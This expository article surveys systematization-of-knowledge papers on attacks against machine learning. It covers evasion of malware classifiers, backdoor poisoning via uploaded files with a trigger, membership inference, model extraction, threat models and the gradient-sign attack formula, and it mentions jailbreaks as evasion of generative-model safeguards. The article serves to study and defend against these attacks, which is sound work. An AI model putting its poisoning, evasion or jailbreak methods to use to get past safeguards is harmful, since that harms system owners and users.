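# Systematization of Knowledge Papers on Attacks Against Machine Learning

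## The attacks and the two research communities

A systematization of knowledge (SoK) paper is a peer-reviewed article that a security conference judges on its treatment of existing work rather than on new results. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy created the format in 2010, and researchers have since written SoK papers about attacks on machine learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject posted between 2021 and July 2024. Some attacks make a finished model give wrong answers. Others corrupt a model during training or extract information that its owner meant to keep private.

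### A malware classifier

A malware classifier is a model that sorts files into malicious and benign. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how a security company typically builds one. The training files come mostly from threat intelligence platforms, online services where anyone, including attackers, can upload a file. The platform runs existing antivirus engines on each file and labels it based on their verdicts. A company needs tens to hundreds of millions of these labelled files, far too many to screen carefully, and may add a small set vetted by its own staff.

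Software then turns each file into features, which are numbers describing it. For a PDF, these might be counts of certain keywords in the file's internal structure. The model is a function with adjustable parameters that takes the features and returns a verdict. In training, a learning algorithm adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a measure of how far the model's verdicts are from the labels. The developers then try the model on a test set of labelled files that they kept out of training. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2018) use this same example in *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* to define accuracy as the share of test files for which the prediction matches the label.

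The company then ships the model, which starts classifying new files. Researchers call this stage test time, inference or deployment. "Test time" can be misleading because it covers the whole period the model is in use, not only the developers' check.

### What an attacker can do to it

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input at test time, without changing the model, until the model gets it wrong. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A malware author can make only some changes, because the altered file still has to do its damage. In a PDF, adding an embedded object is easy, but removing one tends to corrupt the file. The simulated attacker in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first published in 2013) could therefore only add keywords. A linear classifier, which sums weighted keyword counts, almost always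 accepted the malicious file as benign after 5 to 10 additions. The counterpart for chatbots and other generative models is the jailbreak, a prompt written to get past safeguards against unacceptable output. *SoK: Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (Duddu, He and colleagues, 2026) classes jailbreaks as evasion.

Poisoning happens earlier, when the attacker corrupts the training data or the training process. Some poisoning degrades the model's overall performance, and some targets a few chosen files. The upload page of a threat intelligence platform is an obvious place to introduce poisoned data. Vassilev and colleagues list a documented incident at one such platform, VirusTotal, where somebody submitted many similar but not identical samples from one ransomware family so that classifiers would misclassify that family.

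A backdoor attack is poisoning with a trigger. In the attack Severi and colleagues describe, the trigger is a particular combination of feature values, which the attacker puts into harmless programs and uploads. Antivirus engines correctly label these programs benign, and the classifier learns to associate the trigger with benign software. Later the attacker builds the same trigger into real malware. The attacker wants the model's classification of every ordinary file to stay unchanged, so that accuracy on a clean test set doesn't reveal the attack.

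Membership inference is a privacy attack in which the attacker has a record and wants to know whether it was in the training data. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016) relied on the tendency of a model's predictions on its training records to differ from its predictions on other records. They trained a second model to recognise the difference and tested it on models built with commercial services from Google and Amazon, using data that included hospital discharge records. In a hypothetical case for the malware classifier, a spy might want to know whether a piece of custom malware was in the training set, because that would mean somebody had found it.

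Data reconstruction goes further and recovers the contents of training records. Against the malware classifier, a hypothetical attack might yield the keyword counts of a confidential document an employee had uploaded for scanning. Attacks vary in how much they recover. Model inversion, an early attack of this kind on classifiers, produces something representative of a class, but Vassilev and colleagues point out that it cannot directly reconstruct the training data.

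In model extraction, the attacker sends inputs to a model, records its outputs and uses them to build a copy. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, a 2016 paper on commercial prediction services, reports copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of possible inputs, even when the service returned only a label. Those attacks needed up to 100 times as many queries as attacks that could also use the service's confidence scores. *Stealing and Evading Malware Classifiers and Antivirus at Low False Positive Conditions* (Rigaki and Garcia, 2022) applies extraction to malware classifiers and antivirus products. Extraction helps with evasion because a malware author who has a copy can test evasive files against it as often as needed without sending any to the antivirus company.

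### Why a success rate needs a threat model

A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Biggio and colleagues wrote theirs out before running any experiment. Their attacker wanted the classifier to pass a malicious PDF with high confidence, and could add keywords up to a fixed maximum. In one version the attacker knew the whole model, and in the other only its type and its features. (Papernot and colleagues later proposed a threat model for the whole field.)

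Without these details, a success rate means very little. A 90% success rate could describe an attacker who added two keywords or one who added fifty. How readily the classifier flags files also matters, since nobody can evade a classifier that flags every file. To account for this, Biggio and colleagues set each classifier to wrongly flag 0.5% of benign files, then plotted the share of malware it missed against the number of keywords the attacker could add.

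The effort behind the attack also matters, as work on PDF malware shows. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov built a detector and attacked it themselves. Their most aggressive strategy got only 0.025% of malicious files past a non-linear classifier, one whose score is not a simple weighted sum. They had no rigorous explanation, but suspected that the non-linear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field by Biggio and Roli, explains that the attack was good enough for linear classifiers but too simple for non-linear ones. A stronger attacker can follow the gradient, the direction in feature space along which the classifier's score changes fastest, which is straightforward to compute for many non-linear models. The 2013 evasion paper, which Šrndić and Laskov co-wrote, used this method. *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018),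 a review of the PDF attacks, calls the paper the first demonstration that non-linear malware detectors are vulnerable at test time. Šrndić and Laskov later used the method to overturn their own earlier conclusion, which had treated the result of one attack as a property of the classifier.

A threat model also has to fit the setting where the machine learning model will be used. Much of the research on backdoors assumed that the victim outsources training and the attacker fully controls it. Severi and colleagues argue that this hardly applies to security companies, which either train in-house or rent hardware and keep control of the software. The attacker also can't choose the labels, because other companies' antivirus engines assign them. A backdoor that depends on mislabelled files could therefore perform very well in a paper's experiments but be useless against these companies.

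### White-box, black-box and adaptive attacks

The labels "white-box" and "black-box" roughly describe what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's internals, such as its architecture and parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send it inputs and look at the outputs. Anything in between is grey-box, though papers draw these lines in different places. For the malware classifier, a white-box attacker might be a former employee with the model file, and a black-box attacker might be anyone who buys the antivirus product and scans files with it.

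Despite the name, black-box attackers usually know something about their target. Biggio and Roli observe that they must at least know what the system is for and roughly what kind of features it uses. For example, if a system classifies programs by their behaviour when run, adding code that never runs will achieve nothing, and an attacker who doesn't know this will waste every query spent on it.

The gap between the two kinds of access can also be small in practice. In the PDF experiments, the less informed attacker knew the type of classifier and the features but not the parameters or the training data. The attacker collected 100 files, a fifth of the size of the original training set, labelled them by querying the target, trained a substitute model on them and attacked the substitute. The resulting files got past the real classifier only slightly less often than those of the attacker who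 knew everything. The experiment was small, with 1,000 PDFs in all, but it is a reason to doubt that keeping a model secret protects it much.

Vassilev and colleagues say that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, even if few real attackers have such access. Real attackers may use simpler methods. The same taxonomy describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. Among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked uncertain, researchers found 100 adversarial examples, whose creators had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images, not mathematical optimisation.

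An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Suppose the company notices that evasive PDFs contain oddly many comments, and adds a filter for that. The company could then truthfully report that its defence stops all the old attack files. But an attacker who knows about the filter will pad the file with something else, such as extra pages. Testing with the old files measures only how well the filter stops attackers who don't know about it.

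Something similar happened in the PDF experiments, though nobody had intended a defence. Neural networks at first looked much more robust than the other classifiers because their scores were nearly flat over large regions, where an attack that followed the gradient stopped after a few steps. Biggio and colleagues then added a second term to the attack, which rewarded changes that made the malicious file resemble known benign ones, and the networks' advantage largely disappeared. Later researchers proposed defences that hid the gradient on purpose. One of them, defensive distillation, failed once attackers computed gradients on a substitute model instead.

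### Two routes to the same attack

Security researchers began studying these attacks through spam. In 2004 Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, showed that a few well-chosen word changes could get a message past a linear spam filter while keeping it readable. In 2006 Marco Barreno and colleagues asked more generally whether machine learning could be secure, and sorted the possible attacks into those at training time and those at test time. The first known poisoning attack, on a system that generated signatures for computer worms, dates from the same year. The 2013 evasion paper belongs to this line of work. Its starting point was an attacker already trying to get malware past a detector, and its aim was to find out how far that attacker could get.

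Machine learning researchers usually judged models by their average accuracy on a test set. This is sensible as long as future inputs resemble the training data, but an attacker has every reason to supply inputs that don't. Christian Szegedy and colleagues found the same weakness in deep neural networks without having attackers in mind (accounts date the finding to 2013 or 2014). According to Biggio and Roli, the group wanted to understand what image classifiers had learned, so it looked for the smallest change to a picture that would change its label. The group expected the background or the object to be visibly altered, but the changes were almost invisible. It named the altered images "adversarial examples". Biggio and Roli have a stake in this history, since they complain that later papers wrongly date the field from 2014 and overlook earlier work, including some of their own. But the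 NIST taxonomy also describes the two discoveries as independent.

The different starting points led to different tests. Both tests alter an original input x to produce x′, and d(x, x′) is the distance between the two. Biggio's group set a maximum distance d_max and looked for the x′ with the lowest malware score g(x′), subject to d(x, x′) ≤ d_max. Szegedy's group minimized d(x, x′), subject to the model labeling x′ differently from x. The first method shows how much damage a given amount of tampering can do, and repeating it with larger values of d_max gives a curve. The second finds the least tampering that changes the label. Biggio and Roli argue that only the first is a proper security test, because an attacker has no reason to stop just past the decision boundary, where a slight adjustment of the threshold would catch the file.

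The two communities also used different terms: security researchers wrote about evasion and violations of integrity or availability, while machine learning researchers wrote about adversarial examples and robustness. In 2018, Papernot and colleagues still described the work as fragmented, with no unified lexicon. Some of the difference came from the data. A person may look at an altered picture, and it should still look like the original, so it is natural to require a small distance between the two. That requirement suits PDF malware less well, because nobody looks at a file's keyword counts, and a malware author who can add ten comments can usually add fifty.

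## How the SoK format works and how it reached machine learning

Security researchers complained about fragmented knowledge well before Papernot and colleagues made the same complaint about attacks on machine learning. In November 2008, the US National Science Foundation, the National Security Agency and IARPA, which funds research for the intelligence services, held a workshop in California on the science of security. The SoK format grew out of discussions there, according to *Systematizing Systematization of Knowledge*, a website with a public list of SoK papers. The IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, often called "Oakland" after the city where it used to meet, issued the first call for SoK papers in 2009, for its 2010 meeting.

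### The organisers' reasons and rules

In the symposium's *Systematization of Knowledge Frequently Asked Questions*, the organisers complained that security researchers tended to forget earlier work and produced too many incremental results that added little to general understanding. Some members blamed the publication system because the top security conferences, including Oakland, favoured novel contributions, so researchers had no prominent place to publish a synthesis of earlier work.

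The organisers expected to accept two to four SoK papers, but were prepared to accept none if the submissions were poor and more than four if enough were outstanding. A programme committee of researchers would review both SoK and research papers but judge them by separate criteria, and SoK papers would not take slots from research papers. The SoK deadline fell six days after the research deadline, so the organisers warned that they would reject late research papers submitted as SoKs without reviewing them.

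They were less sure how an SoK would affect its author's career. They could not tell hiring and promotion committees how to count one, but hoped that people would treat it as comparable to an ordinary Oakland paper. The symposium published five SoKs in 2010. The 2011 FAQ repeats the earlier text almost word for word but omits the warning about late papers.

### What reviewers ask for

In the symposium's 2010 *Call For Papers*, the organisers asked for work that "evaluates, systematizes, and contextualizes existing knowledge". Suitable papers included surveys with useful perspectives on a major research area, papers that supported or challenged long-held beliefs with compelling evidence, and extensive, realistic evaluations of competing approaches to a problem. Reviewers were to apply the same standards as for research papers, but judge value to the community instead of novelty.

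The organisers of the 2026 and 2027 symposia use much of the same language in their calls for papers, but they are stricter about surveys. A survey now needs an important new viewpoint or a convincing, comprehensive new taxonomy, and the committee may reject one that has no such insight without a full review. The research area must be established as well as major. Papers that test long-held beliefs are still welcome. The calls no longer list evaluations of competing approaches among their examples, but they don't forbid them.

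The rules on new results have also become stricter. In 2010 reviewers were told only not to emphasise them. Now the committee accepts an SoK for its treatment of existing work and its value to the community, not for any new results. This matters for SoK papers on machine learning because several of them report large experiments. On a plain reading of the rule, re-running ten published attacks and finding that most of them fail would count towards acceptance, because evidence against a long-held belief is a listed ground, but adding an eleventh attack that beats the other ten would earn no credit.

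Other venues distinguish SoKs from surveys in similar ways. The USENIX Security Symposium, another leading security conference, defines an SoK in its 2027 call for papers as a paper that goes beyond summarising earlier research. It should analyse existing approaches, identify their gaps and limitations, and offer new insights or perspectives on a major area. The conference no longer accepts replication submissions, so an SoK may be one of the few ways left to publish a re-test of other people's work there.

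*Systemization of Knowledge (SoK) Papers*, by the editors of the Journal of Systems Research (JSys), gives the most practical description of the format. A junior PhD student who reads an SoK should learn where the area stands and which problems to work on. The best SoKs would set a field's agenda for the next five years, though the editors don't require this of every paper. They will not reject an SoK for lacking a novel technique or experiments. They may reject one that is a simple literature survey or that covers a new area with few papers, and the editor-in-chief checks for both faults before sending a submission to reviewers. The restriction on new areas makes the format slow to reach a new subject, because researchers must first publish enough papers to systematise.

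Some of the rules cover labelling and length. In 2010 authors marked a paper as an SoK only by ticking a box on the submission form, and titles from the first three years have no special label. From 2013 the titles on the public list begin with "SoK:", and the symposium now requires both the prefix and the box. The first SoKs could have up to 15 pages, including references and appendices. Authors submitting to the 2027 symposium have 13 pages of text and up to five more for references and appendices, but an SoK's references don't count towards the limit. This exemption lets authors cite a large literature without giving up space to discuss it.

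The symposium also publishes a meta-review with every accepted paper. The committee explains in fewer than 500 words why it accepted the paper and lists its remaining concerns. The authors may publish a reply within the same limit. If they revise the paper, a shepherd checks the changes and removes any concerns they have addressed. The meta-review is useful for an SoK because a reader can see whether the committee valued the taxonomy, the viewpoint or the evidence, and which of these it doubted.

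### "Outside the Closed World"

One of the five papers from 2010 was about machine learning, as a tool for defenders rather than a target. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson wrote *Outside the Closed World: On Using Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection* about systems that watch network traffic for attacks. Most systems in use looked for signatures, which are patterns of known attacks. Researchers had spent years on an alternative, anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags deviations. Such a system could in principle catch new attacks, but hardly anyone ran one on a real network, even though machine learning was doing well in spam filtering, product recommendation and the recognition of printed text.

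Sommer and Paxson compared intrusion detection with these more successful applications, without running experiments, and argued that it was a fundamentally harder task. Learning algorithms are better at recognising things that resemble their training examples than at recognising something new. A spam filter learns from both spam and legitimate mail, but an anomaly detector learns only from normal traffic and has to treat everything else as suspicious. This makes sense only if the training data covers all normal activity. That assumption is the "closed world" of the title, and it does not hold for real networks.

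Errors also do more harm in intrusion detection than in product recommendation. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses very little, while a false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage. Because attacks are rare, even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a network has a million connections a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector that catches all 100 and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the rest will still raise about 1,000 false alarms, so ten of every eleven alarms will be false. Stefan Axelsson had made this point roughly a decade earlier, and Sommer and Paxson built on it.

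A detector's alarm may be of little use even when it is correct, because it shows only that some traffic is unusual, and the operator needs to know whether it is an attack. That can depend on local policy, since a university might allow file sharing that a bank forbids. Sommer and Paxson called this problem the semantic gap. They added that traffic varies so much, even on one network over a few hours, that "normal" is hard to define.

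Their last difficulty was evaluation. Traffic contains private information, so organisations rarely release it, and researchers had relied on two public datasets from the late 1990s, one derived from the other. The datasets contained simulated traffic from 1998, so a good score on them was weak evidence of how well a system would work on a network in 2010.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers using machine learning to start with a threat model that describes the kind of network the system would protect, the harm a missed attack would do, the attackers' likely skills and resources, and how much evasion matters. Researchers should then pick a narrow task and choose a tool to fit it, rather than choosing the algorithm first. They should test on real traffic, ideally from several networks, and examine individual results by hand, including the correct ones. To show why correct results need checking,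 Sommer and Paxson retold a well-known story, possibly a legend, about a neural network that seemed to find tanks in photographs but had learned to tell cloudy skies from clear ones.

They were fairly relaxed about evasion. They reasoned that the risk of a sophisticated evasion attack was small in many environments, because exploiting the particulars of a learned model takes time and expertise, and most attackers were looking for any vulnerable site rather than a specific victim. Three years later, the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues showed that evasion works against a malware detector. The experiments don't exactly refute the earlier argument, because they didn't show that ordinary attackers would bother.

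### Testing the same field again

In 2023 the European version of the symposium published an SoK on the same field, co-written by Pavel Laskov, who had also co-written the 2013 evasion paper. In *SoK: Pragmatic Assessment of Machine Learning for Network Intrusion Detection*, Apruzzese, Laskov and Schneider (2023) reported that the people who run networks were still sceptical of machine learning. Apruzzese and colleagues put much of the blame on how researchers write papers. Researchers typically set out to show that a new method outperforms earlier ones, and leave out things an operator would need to know before installing it, such as what hardware it needs. Apruzzese and colleagues concluded that the published research hardly allowed anyone to estimate what machine learning was worth in this field.

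Apruzzese and colleagues proposed a "pragmatic assessment", an evaluation that covers the factors affecting real use. They carried one out by re-testing existing methods for classifying malicious traffic under hundreds of configurations, in various adversarial scenarios and on four hardware platforms. They also ran a study with security practitioners to check their claims. Sommer and Paxson's 2010 SoK had argued from comparison and experience that the problem was hard, whereas Apruzzese and colleagues collected measurements that earlier authors had not supplied. Their complaint also differs slightly from Sommer and Paxson's, since even an excellent method can appear in a paper that gives an operator no way to tell that it is excellent.

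Researchers have cited *Outside the Closed World* heavily, but its advice on evaluation has had less effect than the citations suggest. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Campos, 2026) collected recent results on popular public datasets and found that almost all were near-perfect, including 100% accuracy for a decision tree. The studies usually split the records at random into training and test sets. Each record is a flow, a summary of a connection that includes details such as packet sizes and timing. One attack, such as a long run of password guesses, can produce many nearly identical flows. A random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set, so the model is partly tested on an attack it was trained on.

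Campos first reproduced typical studies with random splits, then repeated the tests by training on all the attack campaigns but one and testing on the one left out. Performance was often much lower. Models that only separated attacks from benign traffic often kept acceptable overall scores, but models that identified the type of attack frequently missed the rarer types. Models trained on one dataset also performed poorly on closely related ones.

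Leakage between training and test sets may not account for the whole drop. Some datasets don't mark where one campaign ends and another begins, so Campos sometimes used whole days instead. Campos also grouped similar attacks under one label, so some of the held-out days contained attack tools that were absent from the training data. That is a fair test of whether a detector can generalise, but it is harder than a test that only removes duplicates. Either way, the published scores are weak evidence of how well the model detects unseen attacks, which was the original reason for trying machine learning.

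### New venues and the first papers on attacks

The format spread to other venues slowly at first, then quickly. *Other Conferences with SoK Papers*, a companion page to the public list, includes 29 conferences, workshops and journals that have accepted SoKs since Oakland started doing so. The earliest was AISec, a workshop on artificial intelligence and security, in 2012. The IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy (EuroS&P) and the Privacy Enhancing Technologies Symposium (PETS) followed in 2016. The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML), which covers the overlap between security and machine learning, accepted SoKs from its first meeting in 2023, and USENIX Security started accepting them in 2024. The page does not include any of the large general machine learning conferences (NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR).

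Machine learning became a normal subject for a security conference. The 2010 Oakland call for papers suggested 24 topics, none of them about machine learning. The 2026 call included four machine learning topics, covering new attacks, confidentiality, integrity and verification.

The public list, which covers Oakland, EuroS&P, PETS, SaTML and USENIX Security, shows when SoK authors took up attacks against machine learning. The table below counts papers whose titles indicate that they are mainly about attacks on models or defences against such attacks. Where there is a range, the higher figure includes a doubtful case, shown in brackets.

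| Year | SoK papers on the list | On attacks against machine learning | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2017 | 38 | 0 | |
| 2018 | 3 | 1 | The whole field |
| 2019–2020 | 14 | 0 | |
| 2021 | 18 | 1 | Speech and speaker recognition |
| 2022 | 19 | 1 | Watermarks in image classifiers |
| 2023 | 25 | 2–3 | Certified robustness; privacy games (tools against facial recognition) |
| 2024 | 33 | 5 | Model extraction (two papers); black-box attacks; explanations under attack; side effects of defences |
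| 2025, incomplete | 13 | 1–2 | Membership inference on language models (copyright auditing of training data) |

The 2018 paper, by Papernot and colleagues, appeared five years after the PDF evasion experiments. Eight of the eleven clear cases date from 2023 or later. No title on the list mentions poisoning.

Some of the growth comes from new venues. Of the five papers in 2024, two appeared at USENIX Security, which first accepted SoKs that year, and one at SaTML. Oakland published the other two, the same number as in 2023. The apparent fall in 2025 is not evidence of a real decline, because the list has no entries for that year from EuroS&P or USENIX Security. Its coverage of EuroS&P starts in 2017 and of PETS in 2019, although both accepted SoKs earlier, and it leaves out workshops.

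Selecting papers by title also has problems. The 2023 paper by Apruzzese and colleagues tested adversarial scenarios, but it is not in the table because its main subject is whether the detectors are useful. A looser definition would allow several more papers from 2023 and 2024, including some on privacy-preserving computation. There would still be almost no papers from before 2021, and most would date from after 2022.

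### Surveys in machine learning, and arXiv's rule

Machine learning surveys usually appear in journals. Biggio and Roli's history of adversarial machine learning, for example, came out in *Pattern Recognition*. Transactions on Machine Learning Research (TMLR), a journal founded in 2022, is perhaps the closest relative of the SoK track. Its reviewers consider whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, but they don't require novelty. The journal also gives some surveys a special certification. Security surveys appear in journals too. To check whether anyone had already reviewed the subject of *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis*, Spring and Illari (2018) searched *ACM Computing Surveys* and Oakland's SoK papers as two common sources. Unlike a journal survey, an SoK paper is part of the main programme of a leading conference,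 where it is presented in front of the people whose work it criticises.

Authors in both communities also post papers on arXiv, a free online repository for preprints, papers that may not have been peer-reviewed. On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* (2025) that its computer science section would consider review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer-reviewed and accepted them. arXiv was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and the announcement, as quoted by 404 Media, described many of them as "little more than annotated bibliographies". Language models had made such articles quick to write. arXiv presented the change as stricter enforcement of existing rules, since it had never officially accepted reviews except at its moderators' discretion.

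SoKs are hard to classify because security conferences insist that they are more than surveys, but their titles and abstracts usually say that they organise existing work. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (Elazar and Antoniak, 2026) reports, citing a contact at arXiv, that the initial filter uses only the title and abstract, and that a human moderator then decides on the papers it flags. An SoK with substantial new experiments might therefore get through as a research paper, but only if the abstract makes the experiments prominent.

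The rule matters more to security researchers than to machine learning researchers. Using their own classifier, Elazar and Antoniak estimated that reviews, surveys and position papers made up 15.2% of arXiv's papers in Cryptography and Security, against 5.7% in Machine Learning. Security reviews also had the highest estimated rate of machine-written text of the ten computer science fields they compared, at 25% or 31% depending on the detection method, and they could not explain why. But they thought the rule targeted the wrong papers, since by their estimate computer scientists posted about 4,800 reviews with machine-written abstracts in 2025, compared with about 26,800 other papers with such abstracts.

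If arXiv treats an SoK as a review, the main consequence is delay. Oakland lets authors post a preprint while the committee is considering their paper. Authors who submitted to the second round for 2026 waited from 13 November to 9 March for a decision, so arXiv's rule could keep an accepted SoK off the site for about four months. A rejected one would stay off until another venue accepted it, and Oakland makes authors wait a year from the original submission before trying again. Authors can still post elsewhere. Stanford Libraries, for example, have offered Stanford authors the university's repository. The number of SoK papers that arXiv has turned away is unknown. Elazar and Antoniak asked for data on submissions that never appeared but did not get it.

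*AI-Augmented Research* (2026) contains a more theoretical objection, based on a model of what happens when an AI system summarises a literature that AI has partly written. Suppose that a share s of papers simply repeats the AI's conclusion, that each of the other papers is right with probability q, and that reviewers accept a paper contradicting the AI with probability r. When the AI is wrong, the majority of accepted papers will still be right as long as

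s < 1 − 1/(q(1 + r)).

When q is 0.9, a server that accepts every paper (r = 1) can tolerate up to 44% of papers repeating the AI. If reviewers accept only half of the dissenting papers (r = 0.5), the limit drops to 26%. A repository that requires peer review therefore takes on the reviewers' bias as well as their judgement. This may apply less to SoKs, because Oakland's organisers explicitly invite papers that challenge long-held beliefs, which should raise r.

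The rule might also make the prefix more informative. Anyone can put "SoK:" in a title, and authors have long used it on papers that are missing from the public list. *SoK: Applying Machine Learning in Security - A Survey* (2016) calls itself both an SoK and a survey, two labels that conferences now try to keep separate. *SoK: Realistic Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Intelligent Network Intrusion Detection* (2023) would have added another title on evasion to the count. If arXiv's moderators apply the rule to such papers, a new SoK there will have passed peer review, though not necessarily at a conference that holds SoKs to Oakland's criteria.

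## A common threat model for machine learning

Papernot and colleagues posted a preprint of their SoK in 2016 and presented it at the IEEE European Symposium on Security and Privacy in April 2018. They complained that research was fragmented across fields including machine learning, security, statistics and the theory of computation. For example, a statistician might study learning from noisy data and a security researcher might study poisoning, although poisoned data is one kind of noisy data. Papernot and colleagues proposed a single threat model and used it to sort the published attacks and defences. Their taxonomy covers the whole system around the model, whereas earlier ones concentrated on the learning algorithm.

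### The pipeline as an attack surface

An attack surface is the set of places where an attacker can target a system. Papernot and colleagues drew it as a chain of steps that starts and ends in the physical world. In a car that reads traffic signs, a camera photographs the sign, software converts the image into an array of numbers between 0 and 1, the model turns the array into a probability for each kind of sign, and the car brakes. A network intrusion detector captures packets, computes the probability of an attack from them, and may then shut down part of the network.

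An attacker can interfere at any step, for instance by altering the sign, the stored image, the model or the signal to the brakes. Training is also open to attack, because somebody has to collect and check the data. If the model keeps learning while in use, an attacker can gradually change its behavior by submitting chosen inputs.

An attacker who can't feed numbers directly into the model needs changes that survive the steps that process an input before it reaches the model. Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial images and photographed the printouts, and an object recognition model still misclassified the photographs. Blurring and changes in contrast did not reliably undo the effect. One of the SoK's take-aways is that physical attacks like this need adapted and often larger changes. Papernot and colleagues saw some hope for defenders, since a model may have fewer exploitable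 errors if attackers can make only physically possible changes.

### Who trusts whom

The published version has a short part on trust that the preprint lacks. For example, an organisation might use face recognition to log people in. Its IT department owns the data, a software vendor supplies the system, employees use it, and outsiders may be able to influence its inputs. Whoever analyses the system's security has to decide whether to trust each of these fully, partly or not at all. Papernot and colleagues did not recommend any particular way of assigning trust, and thought a list of good ones was probably impossible.

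These decisions determine which attacks matter. An organisation that distrusts its vendor must consider that the vendor may have tampered with the training algorithm. One that trusts the vendor but not its own employees should worry more about what those employees can learn by querying the model.

### Ladders of capability

Papernot and colleagues ranked attackers by strength, separately for training time and test time. The weakest attacker at training time can only read some of the training data, which may be enough to train a substitute model and practise attacks on it. A stronger attacker can inject new records, as a malicious user might, and a still stronger one can modify existing records. The strongest can corrupt the learning algorithm itself, which is very difficult to defend against.

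At test time, the weakest attacker can reach the model only through the pipeline, for instance by holding a sign up to the camera. A stronger attacker can query the model directly. Both are black-box attackers. White-box attackers are stronger still, because they know the model's architecture, its parameters or both. White-box access is plausible because companies put compressed models on smartphones, where an attacker may be able to reverse-engineer them.

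The paper distinguishes white-box from black-box attacks inconsistently. Its section on capabilities classifies an attacker with information about the original training data as white-box, but its table of published attacks lists several attackers with access to training data as black-box. The paper gave the field shared labels, but readers still have to check what the attacker knew in each case.

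### Four kinds of goal

Computer security traditionally sorts attacks by whether they harm confidentiality, integrity or availability. Papernot and colleagues added privacy as a fourth property.

Confidentiality and privacy both concern information leaks, but they differ in who trusts whom. A financial firm that doesn't trust its customers may want to keep its trading model confidential. Patients whose records helped train a medical model may worry about their privacy if other people can query the model.

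An attack on integrity makes the model produce an output the attacker wants, such as a wrong label or a lower confidence score. Lowering the confidence is enough to evade an intrusion detector that raises an alarm only above some level of confidence. An attack on availability prevents legitimate users from getting meaningful outputs or from using the system at all.

### Two attacks in the grid

The SoK's main table classifies published test-time attacks by what the attacker knows and can reach (rows) and what the attacker wants (columns). For example, Mahmood Sharif and colleagues printed a pattern on eyeglass frames that made a face recognition model misidentify the wearer. They knew the model's internals, but the pattern had to work through a camera. In the membership inference attack by Shokri and colleagues, the attacker queries a model and studies its confidence scores.

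| | Eyeglass frames | Membership inference |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | White-box | Black-box |
| Access to inputs and outputs | Through the pipeline only | Direct |
| Access to the training data | No | No |
| Goal | Integrity: any wrong identity or, less reliably, a chosen one | Privacy: whether a record was in the training data |

The grid shows that the two success rates are not comparable, because Sharif's group knew much more about the model but had much less control over its input. It also shows gaps in the research. In the preprint by Papernot and colleagues, the cells for black-box attackers who want a particular wrong label are all empty. By 2018, two of them had entries.

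Some of the placements are awkward. Model extraction is in a privacy column, although the text treats it mainly as a confidentiality issue. One row describes attackers with access to the "input x only", but they also see the label that the model returns, though not the probabilities.

### Why adversarial examples exist and transfer

Some of the published SoK's eight numbered take-aways are brief warnings. The harm from poisoned data is hard to predict, because theory gives only loose bounds on the gap between a model's performance on training data and on new data. A separate theorem limits how much poisoned data any learner can tolerate. Attacks on classifiers extend to agents that learn by trial and error, so changing one frame of a video game can make such an agent take a wrong action.

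Another take-away concerns differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. To guarantee it, developers need to know how sensitive training is to a single record. The known bounds on this sensitivity were loose for neural networks, so developers had to add a lot of random noise, which often made the model less useful.

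The take-aways on adversarial examples build on one another, starting from an explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). Suppose a model multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results. An attacker raises each pixel with a positive weight by a small amount ε and lowers each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. If there are n pixels and the weights have an average size of m, the total shifts by εmn. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and changes of 0.01, the shift is about 0.8, even though each pixel has hardly changed.

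Neural networks are not linear overall, but their designers choose components that behave almost linearly because these are easier to train. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore treated the whole network as if it were linear near the input x, and computed the adversarial example in one step:

x* = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y)).

Here J is the loss, y is the correct label, and ∇J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. They called this the fast gradient sign method and tested it on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, using ε = 0.25 with pixel values from 0 to 1. A network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. People could still read digits altered this much.

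An adversarial example transfers if a second model also gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) reported transfer even between models trained on entirely separate data, though the examples were then considerably less effective. Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons for transfer. A model's errors extend in many directions around an input, so two models' errors are likely to overlap. Models that do the same task about equally well also probably draw similar boundaries between classes.

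There is some evidence for both reasons. In *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017), Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues looked for mutually perpendicular directions in which they could push an image to fool a standard image classifier. They found more than 50 such directions for 30% of the images. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016), by Papernot, McDaniel and four others, compares the signs of two models' gradients pixel by pixel. The signs agreed far more often than they would by chance, especially on the pixels that matter for recognising a digit.

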